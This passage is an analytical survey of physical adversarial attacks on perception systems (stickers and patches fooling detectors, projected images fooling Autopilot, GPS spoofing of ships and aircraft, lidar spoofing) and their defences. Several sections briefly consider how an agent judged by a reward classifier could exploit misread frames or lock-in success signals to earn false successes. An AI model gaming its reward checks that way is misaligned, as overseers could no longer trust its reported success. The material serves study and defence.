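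The experiment measured the share of people whom a surveillance system would still detect. Without a patch this was 100 per cent, because YOLO's own detections were used as the correct answers. A patch of random noise lowered it to 87 per cent, which shows the effect of covering part of the body. The optimised patch lowered it to 26 per cent. A patch optimised to minimise the score for the label "person" left 78 per cent detected. When the search included that score, the patches tended to make YOLO label the person as something else, and one came to look like a teddy bear to both YOLO and human viewers.

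The researchers got these figures by pasting patches into photographs. They also filmed people holding a printed patch and found that it worked "quite well", but published no count. The patch had to sit near the middle of the body, as it had in training, and it did not work well on detectors of a different design, such as Faster R-CNN. Later researchers printed such patterns on T-shirts, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023).

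The survey describes a patch that, placed anywhere in an image, made a detector miss all the other objects. YOLO's average precision, a combined score for finding and labelling objects, fell from 65.7 to 0.02 per cent. The result contradicts Brown and colleagues' expectation that a patch would affect a detector only locally, making it report a toaster but still find everything else.

### From a misread frame to a changed course

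None of these experiments let the software drive a car, and the same error rate per frame can have very different results depending on how the car uses the frames. The stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO did so in 63.5 per cent of outdoor frames. If we assume for simplicity that each frame is an independent trial, a car that follows the majority of five frames would miss the sign about 74 per cent of the time. A car that stops if any of the five frames shows a sign would miss it about 10 per cent of the time, though it would also stop more often for signs that aren't there.

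Real frames are not independent. The failures of a pattern that works only at some distances cluster together, and where they occur matters. A car needs roughly 12 m to stop from 20 mph, so correct readings in the last few metres come too late for it to stop.

Cars also track objects from one frame to the next. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes an attack harder, but that carefully designed patterns still work. Researchers were still debating how such attacks affect the whole vehicle when *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* was published in 2023. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) still describes the neural networks themselves as vulnerable.

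*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Signs also blow over, and some junctions that should have one don't. A self-driving car must therefore cope with missing signs, and if it can, hiding one with stickers gains the attacker little. The argument is weaker when the software reports something false, such as a higher speed limit or a lane that does not exist.

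In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tested whether altered signs could make a production car misread the speed limit. They chose speed signs because most commercial sign readers of the time could read only those. They had no access to the car's software, so they designed the signs to fool their own classifiers and relied on the effect transferring to the car. The alterations were in shades of grey that could pass for wear or sun damage. They expected fewer than 5 per cent of the signs to work on the car.

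To avoid printing hundreds of useless signs, the researchers showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen and photographed them from various angles. They kept roughly 100 that fooled a different classifier in more than 90 per cent of the views, and printed some of these. Then they drove a car past the printed signs on a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40 per cent of the signs fooled the car's sign reader, and these had the same effect on almost every lap.

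The 40 per cent success rate applies only to signs that had passed a strict selection, so it does not mean that two in five altered signs would fool a car. Morgulis and colleagues counted it as a success when the sign reader either reported the false speed limit or froze for about a minute. The freezes are closer to jamming than to spoofing, because a frozen sign reader reports nothing. The experiment recorded the sign reader's output and did not test whether the car would change its speed. It shows that an attacker without access to the car's software can succeed if he can test many candidate signs and has a similar car to try them on.

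According to Morgulis and colleagues, Tencent's Keen Security Lab, a Chinese security research group, switched on a Tesla's automatic wipers in 2019 by showing an image of noise on a screen in front of the car. Heavy blurring of a lane marking could make the car's software miss the lane, and stickers on the road could make it detect a lane that wasn't there. Morgulis and colleagues add that nobody had yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving conditions. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) reports experiments in which Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, followed a fake lane into oncoming traffic. A false lane is more dangerous than a misread sign because the car steers by it continuously.

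Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University reported in 2020 that Autopilot braked for a picture of a pedestrian that they had projected onto the road. It also stopped the car when a road sign appeared briefly in an advertisement on a digital billboard. These were ordinary pictures rather than optimised patterns, and the software labelled them correctly but treated the flat images as solid objects. Projected light also leaves nothing behind for an investigator to find. Nassi and colleagues proposed checking each detected object's depth, surface, lighting and surroundings, because a projection is unlikely to match a real object in all four.

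### A camera that stays in one place

The dispute over distance and angle concerned moving cars. A camera that checks whether a contractor has finished a job usually stays in one place, and the contractor may control the lighting. The test with the glasses, done indoors at a fixed distance, is a better guide to such a camera than any of the road tests. Thys and colleagues point out that an attacker with footage from the target's surroundings could train a patch on it, and they presume this patch would work better there than a general one.

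Stickers on everyday objects can also fool classifiers. Eykholt and colleagues used a single sticker to make a standard classifier label a microwave oven a phone in nine of ten camera positions. Another sticker made it label a coffee mug a cash machine in ten of fourteen. If a reward classifier judges a robot only by the last picture of each attempt, one misread picture is enough to make the judgment wrong, because there is no majority vote across pictures.

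The main obstacle for attackers is not knowing the software. Nearly all the high success rates come from attackers who had a full copy of the network, and patterns worked much less well on software that their designers had not studied. A contractor who submits pictures every day and learns the result of each one can make up for some of this missing knowledge by trial and error, as long as nobody questions the failed attempts.

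An attacker may not have to alter the object being photographed. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker of faint dots that goes on the camera lens. The sticker changes every picture the camera takes but is hard to notice in any of them. This attack is more practical for someone with a reason to be near the camera than for a stranger.

An optimised pattern is only useful to an attacker if it has some advantage over simpler tricks, such as holding a photograph of the finished job in front of the lens. Anyone who checks the camera's pictures will recognise a hand-held photograph as a trick. A patch of odd colours on a wall is just as visible, but Brown and colleagues note that people may mistake it for art, and that many systems run without anyone checking the pictures.

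## 2016 to 2026: GPS spoofing becomes routine at sea and in the air

Between February 2016 and November 2018, 1,311 commercial ships reported being at an airport while they were at sea, many of them repeatedly. *Above Us Only Stars* (2019) counts 9,883 suspected instances of this spoofing across ten locations in Russia, Crimea and Syria. The report is by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates security threats using public data. Journalists had previously identified fewer than 450 affected ships. In 2013, when the Texas researchers diverted a yacht with its captain's consent, nobody had confirmed a malicious attack of this kind.

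### How ships' broadcasts revealed the spoofing

International rules require larger ships to carry AIS, the ship-to-ship identification radio. AIS broadcasts the position calculated by the ship's GNSS receiver, so when the receiver accepts counterfeit signals, everyone in range receives a false position. Companies record these broadcasts, so C4ADS could look for spoofing years after it happened.

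C4ADS searched the records from January 2013 onwards for ships that reported positions at civilian airports. It then compared their tracks by hand with those of other ships, to rule out faulty equipment, and found no spoofing before February 2016. One case that was already public dated from June 2017, when the captain of the *Atria*, off Russia's Black Sea coast, reported that his instruments placed the ship in the middle of Gelendzhik Airport, about 20 km away. More than two dozen other ships reported similar trouble that day.

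The choice of airports suggests that the spoofing was meant to keep drones away. Makers of commercial drones program them to stay out of airport airspace, so a transmitter that gives every nearby receiver an airport's coordinates will make drones land or turn back. The timing supports this explanation. In remote places such as Arkhangelsk and Kerch, the spoofing coincided with visits by President Putin, and 90 per cent of all events took place between six in the morning and ten at night.

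The count excludes ships that the false signals placed somewhere other than an airport, and ships that lost their position altogether. It also depends on traffic, since a transmitter on a coast with no ships nearby would have added nothing to it. Gelendzhik and Sochi, which account for 7,165 of the 9,883 instances, are both close to busy harbours.

University of Texas researchers used a GPS receiver on the International Space Station to trace spoofing in Syria to Russia's Khmeimim airbase. They located the source from the way its signal's frequency shifted as the station passed over. The counterfeit signals carried blank or invalid navigation data. A receiver that locks on to such signals gets no usable position, so this kind of spoofing has the same effect as jamming.

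### Why a receiver accepts an absurd position

The Texas spoofer matched the real signals before it pulled the yacht's position away. Most interference since 2016 has been cruder. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, told Yachting Monthly that in the worst areas, strong jamming first hides the real satellite signals, and the receiver searches for anything that resembles them. It then finds a counterfeit signal louder than the noise. According to Faragher, the vast majority of current receivers accept whatever position and time they find during this search.

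A receiver could reject many such jumps by comparing the new position with the last good one. A ship that loses its signal for ten minutes at 15 knots can have moved about 4.6 km, so a new position 100 km away is impossible. The check gets weaker as the outage lengthens, because the ship could have traveled farther.

Spoofed ships often appear to sail in circles. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens*, Humphreys said that researchers used to joke about "crop circles". He suspects that circling is the default movement in certain cheap spoofers on the open market.

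### From the Black Sea to the Gulf

On 10 May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea on its way to Jeddah. According to *Going dark*, a briefing on shipping accidents by the law firm HFW, hostile actors had reportedly spoofed the ship's GPS, making the ship appear further south than it was and, at one point, 80 km inland.

In June 2025, during a brief war between Israel and Iran, interference spread through the Gulf. Windward, which sells analysis of ship movements, reports in *Middle East on the Precipice* that an average of 972 ships a day were affected between 15 and 18 June, with a low of 693 and a peak of 1,155. Its tracking data showed ships in Iranian ports and in the Omani desert. From 13 to 24 June, Windward counted more than 12,000 incidents and 3,000 affected ships worldwide. DredgeWire (2025) gives a peak of over 1,700 ships on 22 June.

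On 17 June, the tanker *Front Eagle* collided with another tanker, the *Adalynn*, off the United Arab Emirates. A Royal Institute of Navigation report, summarised by Safety4Sea (2026), lists the collision among accidents linked to interference. HFW says spoofing had affected the *Front Eagle* several times beforehand but played no part in the collision. The owner blamed an unspecified navigational error. Hundreds of other ships had false positions that day and did not collide, so the presence of interference doesn't show that it caused the collision.

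The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That day, more than 1,100 commercial ships in the waters of the Emirates, Qatar, Oman and Iran had disrupted navigation, according to a Windward count that CNN's Hunt reported in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*. Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* counts 276 that day, using tracking data from Lloyd's List Intelligence. By 3 March, the Lloyd's List count had reached 655 ships and 1,735 interference events, which typically lasted three to four hours.

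### Two counts of the same war

Lloyd's List Intelligence counted only cargo-carrying ships, which probably explains part of the fourfold difference. The rest may come from how each company decides that a position is false and how long it must stay false to count. In June 2025, for example, Windward left out ships affected only briefly or over short distances. Both companies found that the interference grew quickly. Lloyd's List Intelligence recorded 350 incidents on the first day and 672 on 2 March, while Windward's count of affected ship clusters rose from 21 to 38 in a day.

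Windward's own figures are difficult to reconcile. Its *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* gives more than 1,100 ships both for the first two weeks of the war and for the whole first quarter of 2026. Elsewhere it gives more than 1,650 for the same two weeks. It also reports about 978,000 events in the quarter, 98 per cent of them in the Gulf region. If 1,650 ships accounted for all the Gulf events, each would have had about 580, compared with fewer than three per ship in the Lloyd's List count. The two companies clearly define an event differently.

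For the third quarter of 2026, the shipping news service PortNews quotes Windward's figures of 5,131 incidents a day worldwide and 124,235 distinct vessels. A year earlier, Windward had counted 11,600 vessels in a quarter. A change of method seems a more likely explanation than a real tenfold rise. If Windward now counts a ship once for each day it is affected, 124,235 would mean about 1,350 ships a day, which is closer to the level of June 2025. This is a guess, but Windward has added overlapping counts before. Its total of 18,300 ships for the second half of 2025 is the sum of the two quarters, so it counts ships affected in both quarters twice.

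Comparisons within a single series are safer. Incidents per day rose by only 0.9 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, so interference had levelled off.

### Aircraft

Sweden, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland reported to the UN's civil aviation agency that interference affected about 122,600 flights over northern Europe in the first four months of 2025. In April, interference affected 27.4 per cent of flights in the region, and more than 42 per cent in some areas. The governments located the sources in Russia, including Kaliningrad and St Petersburg. The figures come from press accounts of the governments' report, relayed in *Thousands of flights in Europe affected by Russian GPS jamming* (Volokita, 2025).

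Figures from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, show the same trend. Hunt reports that the number of GPS signal losses affecting aircraft rose by 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024. RTÉ, citing IATA's latest safety report, says interference was 193 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2023 in regions including Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

Airliners have other means of navigation, so most of these flights continued normally. But an airline pilot told Hunt that he and his colleagues had seen their displayed position shift by up to a mile, and that false altitude data had triggered commands to "pull up". Pilots normally have to obey this command at once, but a crew that has received several false ones may hesitate when one is real.

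On 9 November 2026, about 140 airliners lost GPS over the North Sea and nearby countries. The interference began at 17:08 UTC and lasted 19 minutes, according to Dagens PS's *140 flyg tappade GPS över Nordsjön*. Aircraft broadcast their position with an estimate of its accuracy, so analysts can map jamming by finding aircraft whose reported accuracy drops sharply. Hexbird, a project run by the data analyst John Wiseman, used this method to place the source about 190 miles off the English coast.

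One transmitter can affect so many aircraft because they fly high. Radio waves at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their reach to about

d ≈ 4.1 · (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the antenna heights in metres. Between two ships with antennas 30 m above the water, the limit is about 45 km. Between one of those ships and an aircraft at 11,000 m, it is about 450 km, so the area within range is about a hundred times as large.

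At the time, a Russian warship was escorting three sanctioned freighters past the spot. James Droxford, a former naval intelligence officer, called the warship "almost certainly" the source, but Hexbird's analysis "neither identifies the convoy as the source" nor rules it out, according to Freedom Bunker's *'First Time This Far West'* (2026). The Dutch radio authority has opened an inquiry.

Air traffic controllers guided seven flights that had lost GPS into Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport. Britain's air traffic control provider told LBC that it had received no pilot reports of interference that day (*Russian warship suspected of jamming GPS on 140 flights off UK coast*), although Hexbird placed about 40 of the affected aircraft in or near UK-controlled airspace. A count based on pilots' reports would have missed most of the event.

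One expert called it the first such interference he knew of so far west. A year earlier, however, the Royal Navy had reported a Russian research vessel jamming GPS close to Britain, according to RNT Foundation's *Russian vessel jamming GPS, using lasers in "innocent passage" off U.K* (2025). The jamming affected nearby ships.

### Which counts measure spoofing

Many published counts of GPS interference use "jamming" to include spoofing. Windward's *What Is GPS Jamming* defines the term to include false signals as well as blocked ones. Windward's count of 12,000 incidents in June 2025 appears as "spoofing" in one Windward text and as "GPS jamming" in DredgeWire.

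How interference data was collected is a better guide to whether it records jamming or spoofing than the label it was given. A jammed ship stops reporting its position or reports an old one, whereas a spoofed ship seems to jump. Counts based on impossible AIS positions therefore mostly capture spoofing and miss many ships that were only jammed.

| Count | What it is based on | Kind of interference |
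|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, 2016 to 2018 | Ships that reported positions at airports | Spoofing |
| Windward, June 2025 | Ships that reported implausible positions | Mostly spoofing, under the name "jamming" |
| Lloyd's List, 2026 | Cargo ships that appeared off ports in the Emirates | Mostly spoofing, under the name "jamming" |
| Six governments, 2025 | Flights with interference of any kind | Both, merged |
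| IATA, 2021 to 2024 | Aircraft that lost the GPS signal | Mostly jamming |
| Hexbird, November 2026 | Aircraft whose GPS accuracy collapsed | Jamming |

### Bystanders

Most of the ships were not targets. Armed forces interfere with satellite navigation mainly to confuse drones and guided weapons, but a tanker uses the same civil signals as a cheap drone, so a transmitter that covers a port or an airbase can't mislead one without misleading the other. C4ADS found that Russian-flagged ships were among the most affected in almost every location, and that 7,910 of the 9,883 instances happened outside Russian territorial waters.

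Experts disagree about who caused the interference in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Humphreys told Scientific American he was "quite certain" that the Iranians were doing the spoofing. Faragher told Lloyd's List it was most likely Iran's neighbours, trying to protect themselves from Iranian strikes, though he thought Iran was also trying to stop others from using the strait. Both could be right if several transmitters were running at once.

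A few ships may have been deliberate targets. Faragher mentions past accusations that Iran misled particular ships into its territorial waters to seize them, which would require a plausible false position rather than one at an airport. The confusion also helps others, including ships that falsify their own positions, because their false tracks stand out less.

### Why an obvious falsehood still does harm

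An experienced crew whose chart shows its ship on a runway knows that the instruments are wrong, and Humphreys expects such a crew to manage with binoculars, radar and the shoreline. But spoofed ships also broadcast their false positions over AIS, so a captain who knows his own position still cannot tell from the electronic chart where the others are. On an average day 130 to 150 vessels pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which is 21 miles wide at its narrowest, and some of them take kilometres to slow down.

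Other equipment on board uses GNSS for position or time, including the radar, radios, ship's clock and speed log, according to the Royal Institute of Navigation. A spoofer can also send a time far in the past or future, and Faragher suspects that many of the failures sailors reported came from software that couldn't handle an impossible date. He worries most about the beacons that sailors wear in case they fall overboard. The beacon switches on in the water and transmits its GNSS position, so in a spoofed area rescuers may look in the wrong place.

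The institute surveyed more than 100 experts and 300 captains. They reported 20 incidents of physical harm to people, 19 of property damage and 10 of environmental damage in areas with interference. More than 10 per cent said interference had led them into unsafe or unlawful situations. The survey shows that such harm occurs but not how often, because people who have had trouble may be more likely to answer. An incident in a jammed area also may not have resulted from the jamming.

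Spoofing also causes harm ashore, where software reads ships' broadcasts. In June 2025, 97 per cent of the affected ships in Windward's count appeared to jump onto land, which created false port calls in Iran and set off alerts in sanctions-screening systems. HFW knows of innocent owners who had to spend time and money proving that their ships had been elsewhere. Windward's *Q2 2026 Top 9 Maritime Risks* (2026) counts 3.35 million false meetings between ships since the war with Iran began. Like the landlord's software that logged "met", these systems draw conclusions from readings, and they can accept a position that no navigator would believe.

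### The night off Los Angeles

Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach reported GPS outages to the local traffic service. Haley and Goward (2026) collected the evidence in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*. One container ship's broadcast speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, and a tanker's exceeded 30. Another ship stopped sending AIS messages for nearly an hour. Aircraft over the nearby Channel Islands reported similar problems, and government reference stations recorded unusual signal strengths. The disruptions occurred within an hour, over an area more than 100 miles across, and the ships reached port safely.

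According to the local harbour safety committee's minutes from six days later, the Coast Guard and its partners had identified "a GPS testing event as the likely cause". Haley and Goward think the most likely source was a scheduled test at the Point Mugu Sea Range, but say they cannot be certain from the data.

The match in time and place is good evidence that the test caused the interference, because the Coast Guard publishes the test schedule in advance. But such tests are routine, and interference on this scale is rare in American waters. If the test was the cause, something must have made its effects larger than usual, and the public evidence does not show what.

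The kind of interference is also uncertain. Jumps in position are typical of spoofing, but a jammed receiver that keeps losing and regaining satellites can also produce wild positions. Investigators off California had reference stations, cooperative crews and a published schedule, yet they could identify only a likely cause. In the Gulf or the North Sea, the forces involved have reasons to conceal what they did.

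### Signed satellite signals

Since 2025, Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has let users check that the data they receive come from its satellites. It does this without giving every receiver a secret key, which an attacker could extract. Each message carries a short tag calculated with a key that the satellites keep secret at first and publish about half a minute later. The keys form a chain

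Kᵢ₋₁ = F(Kᵢ)

where F is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The satellites publish the keys in order, K₁, then K₂, and so on. Anyone can confirm that a new key leads back to the previous one, but nobody can work out the next one in advance. The receiver stores the message, waits for the key, checks it against the chain and recalculates the tag. A digital signature vouches for the start of the chain.

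A forger can't produce the right tag for a false message until the key is public. After that, anyone can, so the receiver has to know the time to within about half a minute. If a spoofer has already set back the receiver's clock, the receiver might accept messages tagged with old keys.

The method also protects only the contents of the message, meaning the satellites' positions and clock data. Meaconing, the delayed rebroadcast of a genuine signal, changes the arrival time but not the message. Jamming still works because it prevents the receiver from detecting the signal, which leaves nothing to authenticate.

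Adoption is a larger problem. Humphreys estimates that the receivers on ships are about 15 years out of date. Some read only the original civil GPS signal, so they cannot read Galileo's signature. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), he says the same of the built-in GPS receivers on every aircraft now flying.

### Antennas and alarms

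Two or more antennas can measure the direction from which a signal comes, as Edwin Key had proposed before 2001. A wave that arrives at an angle reaches one antenna slightly before the other. The difference in phase is

φ = 2π · d · sin θ / λ

where d is the distance between the antennas, θ is the angle of arrival measured from straight ahead of the pair, and λ is the wavelength, about 19 cm for civil GPS. Each real satellite has its own φ, while all the counterfeits from a single transmitter share one.

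The antennas can also suppress the interference. If the receiver shifts one antenna's signal by φ and subtracts it from the other's, signals from the direction of the interference cancel out, while most satellite signals remain. This works against jamming as well as spoofing. An array with n antennas can cancel about n − 1 directions, so it may not be enough where there are many transmitters, as Faragher says there are in the Gulf. Humphreys says some newer ships and aircraft are beginning to adopt better antennas and receivers, but refitting large fleets is slow and expensive.

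Alarms are cheaper because they only have to warn the crew that something is wrong. In 2020 the European Space Agency tested interference on a ship in the North Sea. Its *Testing satnav spoofing in North Sea* (2020) reports dangerously misleading positions "without an alarm being raised". On 20 October 2026, the Japanese ship classification society ClassNK extended its guidelines on advanced safety measures to ships whose systems detect jamming and spoofing and warn the crew, according to PortNews.

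An alarm helps only if the crew can act on it. In *The Impacts of GNSS Interference on Maritime Safety*, an online discussion among mariners, one contributor describes the radios, radars, satellite compass, AIS and autopilot all sounding at once when GPS fails. The crew then has the extra work of finding out which device each alarm comes from and switching the alarm off.

### Back to radar and the window

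On 1 October 2026, the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency told mariners to practise fixing their position by radar, landmarks, the stars and dead reckoning. The law firm HFW notes that blaming interference is unlikely to reduce a ship's liability for a collision, since the rules at sea already require the crew to use all available means, including radar, to judge the risk.

The old methods have also become harder to use. Younger mariners are less familiar with them, according to Hunt. A radar may also lose its collision-warning functions when GPS fails. This happened to several ships described in Maritime Professional's *Safety Alert*, and their crews continued with a basic radar picture, a magnetic compass and landmarks. A crew with a better receiver on a tablet may be afraid to use it because, according to Humphreys, an insurer would probably refuse to pay after an accident involving unapproved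 equipment.

Dead reckoning, which the Texas researchers automated to detect false positions, needs a speed measurement that doesn't come from GPS. The Royal Institute of Navigation lists the speed log among the systems that needlessly depend on satellite signals, so on some ships the cross-check may fail along with the GPS position it is meant to check. The institute wants manufacturers to remove these dependencies. The UN agencies for shipping, aviation and telecommunications have asked governments to keep conventional navigation aids, according to MarineLink.

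## 2024 to 2026: Attacks on vehicles retested on newer sensors and cars on sale

Until 2023, researchers had tested lidar attacks almost entirely on one sensor, the VLP-16, and sticker attacks mostly on image software whose workings they knew. Several teams have since repeated these experiments on newer lidars and on cars on sale. Most of the stickers failed on the cars. The newer lidars made it very hard to create a false object of a chosen shape, but researchers could still make real objects disappear from the data.

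### Thirty attempts to hide a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four recent cars from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. Each car has a windscreen camera that reads road signs and shows them to the driver. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one read both, so there were five functions to attack.

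The researchers chose three published methods of hiding a sign, including the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues designed. Each had already worked on at least some software other than the model used to design it. None of the original teams had released its code, so the researchers had to rebuild the methods. They optimised each one on two openly available detectors and put the resulting patterns on a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. They then tested all 30 combinations of five functions, three methods and two detectors, driving towards the sign three times for each.

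An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the driver the sign when it applied. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car showed the sign every time. The other two, both on the same car, hid a stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks on unfamiliar software.

The older average is mostly a share of pictures that a research detector misread, while the newer one is a share of complete approaches to a sign. Even so, a published success rate was a poor guide to whether an attack would work on a particular car. Eykholt and colleagues' method, with a reported rate of only 18.9 per cent on unfamiliar software, was one of the two methods that worked. The method with the best reported rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on all four cars, although it had reportedly fooled an unnamed production car.

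Wang and colleagues do not know why one car's stop-sign reader was so easy to fool. They suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that carmakers are slow to adopt newer image software.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands. For safety, they drove at only 5 mph on the roof of a car park. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m to a sign, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph. The camera had far longer than usual to detect the sign, so the attacks might work better on a road.

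### Hiding must work every time, faking only once

The researchers suspected that the cars stored signs after detecting them. To test this, they parked each car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one to three seconds, removed it, waited 20 to 60 seconds, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored in every trial. They kept the sign and its location until they had passed it, whereas ordinary tracking software usually drops an object within three seconds.

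An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must therefore succeed at every moment when the camera could detect it. An attacker who wants the car to report a sign that does not exist needs to succeed only once. If the approach contains m moments at which the car could store a sign, and the attack works at moment i with probability fᵢ, then

P(hide) = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

P(fake) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

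The number of moments is m = d / (v · t), where d is the distance from which the camera can detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time the car needs to store a detection. A car at 30 mph covers 30 m in about 2.2 seconds, so m is about 20 if the car can store a detection in a tenth of a second.

Over 20 independent moments, an attack that works 90 per cent of the time at each moment has about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of hiding the sign throughout the approach, while an attack that works only 10 per cent of the time at each moment has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of faking a sign at least once. The gap is already wide with five moments, the most that Wang and colleagues use in their comparison of the two formulas.

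| Success at each moment | Hiding, 5 moments | Faking, 5 moments | Hiding, 20 moments | Faking, 20 moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 0.1% | 41% | Under 0.1% | 88% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | Over 99.9% | 12% | Over 99.9% |

Assuming independence exaggerates the gap, because a pattern's failures tend to cluster. If a pattern either worked or failed for a whole approach, a 90 per cent attack would hide the sign on 90 per cent of approaches and a 10 per cent attack would fake one on 10 per cent. Real approaches fall between this case and full independence.

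Success also varies with distance, and the car can detect the sign on any stretch where the attack is weak. Against the detector they were designed on, Eykholt and colleagues' stickers hid a stop sign in every frame from 25 to 30 m away but in only 10 per cent of frames from 5 to 10 m. The average over all distances was 56.8 per cent, but the estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6 per cent after accounting for the car's memory of signs it has detected.

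One of the three methods also has a version that fakes signs. On the detector used to design both versions, hiding seemed about three times as effective as faking when results were counted frame by frame. With memory taken into account, faking was more effective, at 87.6 per cent against 45.1 per cent for hiding. On six detectors not used in the design, the figures were 64.2 per cent for faking and 12.4 per cent for hiding.

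These are calculations from tests on research software. The team tested only sign-hiding attacks on the cars, so it has not shown that faking a sign would work on them. Memory also cannot fully explain why the stickers failed, because the one car that did not store signs resisted all six attacks tried on it, while the car that two attacks fooled did store them. Wang and colleagues call memory only "one potential major factor".

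### A success signal that locks in

The same arithmetic applies to any success signal that stays positive after its first positive reading. The heating contractor has to keep the office at 20 °C all day, so his desk lamp has to stay on all day. If the software instead logged "met" as soon as one reading reached 20 °C, he would need the lamp for only a few minutes.

If a reward classifier checks every video frame and ends the attempt at the first "done", even a low error rate per frame can make a false success likely. For example, if it wrongly reports success in 1 per cent of frames, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false success over 100 frames is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. This happens even if the agent doesn't try to exploit the errors, and an agent that can find or prolong the conditions that cause them will get false successes more often.

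One remedy is to require several positive readings in a row. If each reading had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of five consecutive errors would be one in ten billion. But a deliberate falsehood usually lasts from one reading to the next, as when a lamp stays warm or a sticker stays on a wall, so repeated readings add little. A reading from another sensor, or at a time the agent being judged cannot predict, is a better test because it is less likely to share the error.

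It also matters whether a later reading can replace an earlier one, a question Wang and colleagues raise for attacks that turn one sign into another. If the car keeps its first reading, the attacker has to fool it at the greatest distance, where the sign looks smallest. If a later reading of a speed limit overrides an earlier one, the attacker only has to fool the car over the last stretch. The last stretch is also all that matters to a judge who looks only at the final reading.

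### Nine lidars instead of one

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine lidar models, both older designs and newer ones that put most of the electronics on a single chip. They also built a spoofer that placed more than 6,000 false points in the data from a VLP-16 lidar, in shapes they chose, including a car, a person and written text. Earlier spoofers had placed at most about 200, and nobody had shown that an attacker could arrange them freely.

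With that many points, an attacker can reproduce the shape of a car and no longer needs to find an odd arrangement that the software mistakes for one. This also weakens the CARLO defence, which relied on the earlier limit on points.

However, a freely chosen pattern was feasible on only one of the nine lidars, the VLP-16, which nearly all earlier studies had used.

Two features protect newer lidars. The first is random pulse timing, which researchers had proposed as a defence years earlier. If the lidar shifts each pulse by a random delay of up to 200 nanoseconds, false pulses sent at regular intervals produce points scattered over 30 m instead of a surface.

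The other feature, pulse coding, lets a lidar recognise its own light. Makers do not publish the details, but measurements suggest that the lidar sends pulses in pairs, varies the gap between them, and accepts only echoes with the matching gap, so a single false pulse has no effect.

Neither feature fully protects real objects from being erased. Sato and colleagues erased them by sending pulses far more often than the lidar does. This attack needs no timing information, so random timing did not stop it. In nearly every direction they attacked, the lidar registered one of these pulses as its echo and reported a random distance, so the real points vanished. According to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*, the team hid five real cars from a newer lidar this way.

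This is closer to jamming than to spoofing, because the lidar outputs noise instead of a plausible scene. Pulse coding held up better against it, though some pairs in a flood of pulses will have the right gap by chance.

### A pedestrian at 60 km/h

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues addressed the difficulty of aiming at a moving car, which earlier researchers had called one of the main obstacles to attacking one. A lidar 100 m away is too small for an ordinary camera to find, so the team's device located it by the infrared light it emits and tracked it as the car approached.

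The team also tested three lidars that code their pulses. The earlier flood of pulses defeated one completely, but removed at most about a fifth of the points from the other two. A refined version concentrated its pulses on the moments when the lidar was scanning the area the team wanted to hide. It removed at least 96 per cent of the points there, but the attacker had to know the lidar's scanning rhythm.

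In the road test, a driver took a car with a roof lidar past a pedestrian standing two metres beside the lane, with the attacking device ten metres from the pedestrian. The researchers recorded how often the detection software missed the pedestrian. They also published how often it found the pedestrian without an attack, which affects how to interpret one of their two results. The table gives the share of missed detections, with the attack at 60 km/h.

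| Distance to the pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128 (coded pulses), no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20 to 30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30 to 40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40 to 50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50 to 60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

On the Livox Horizon, a newer lidar, the software nearly always found the pedestrian at these distances without the attack and almost never did with it. The attack's success rate did not fall as the car's speed rose from 10 to 60 km/h.

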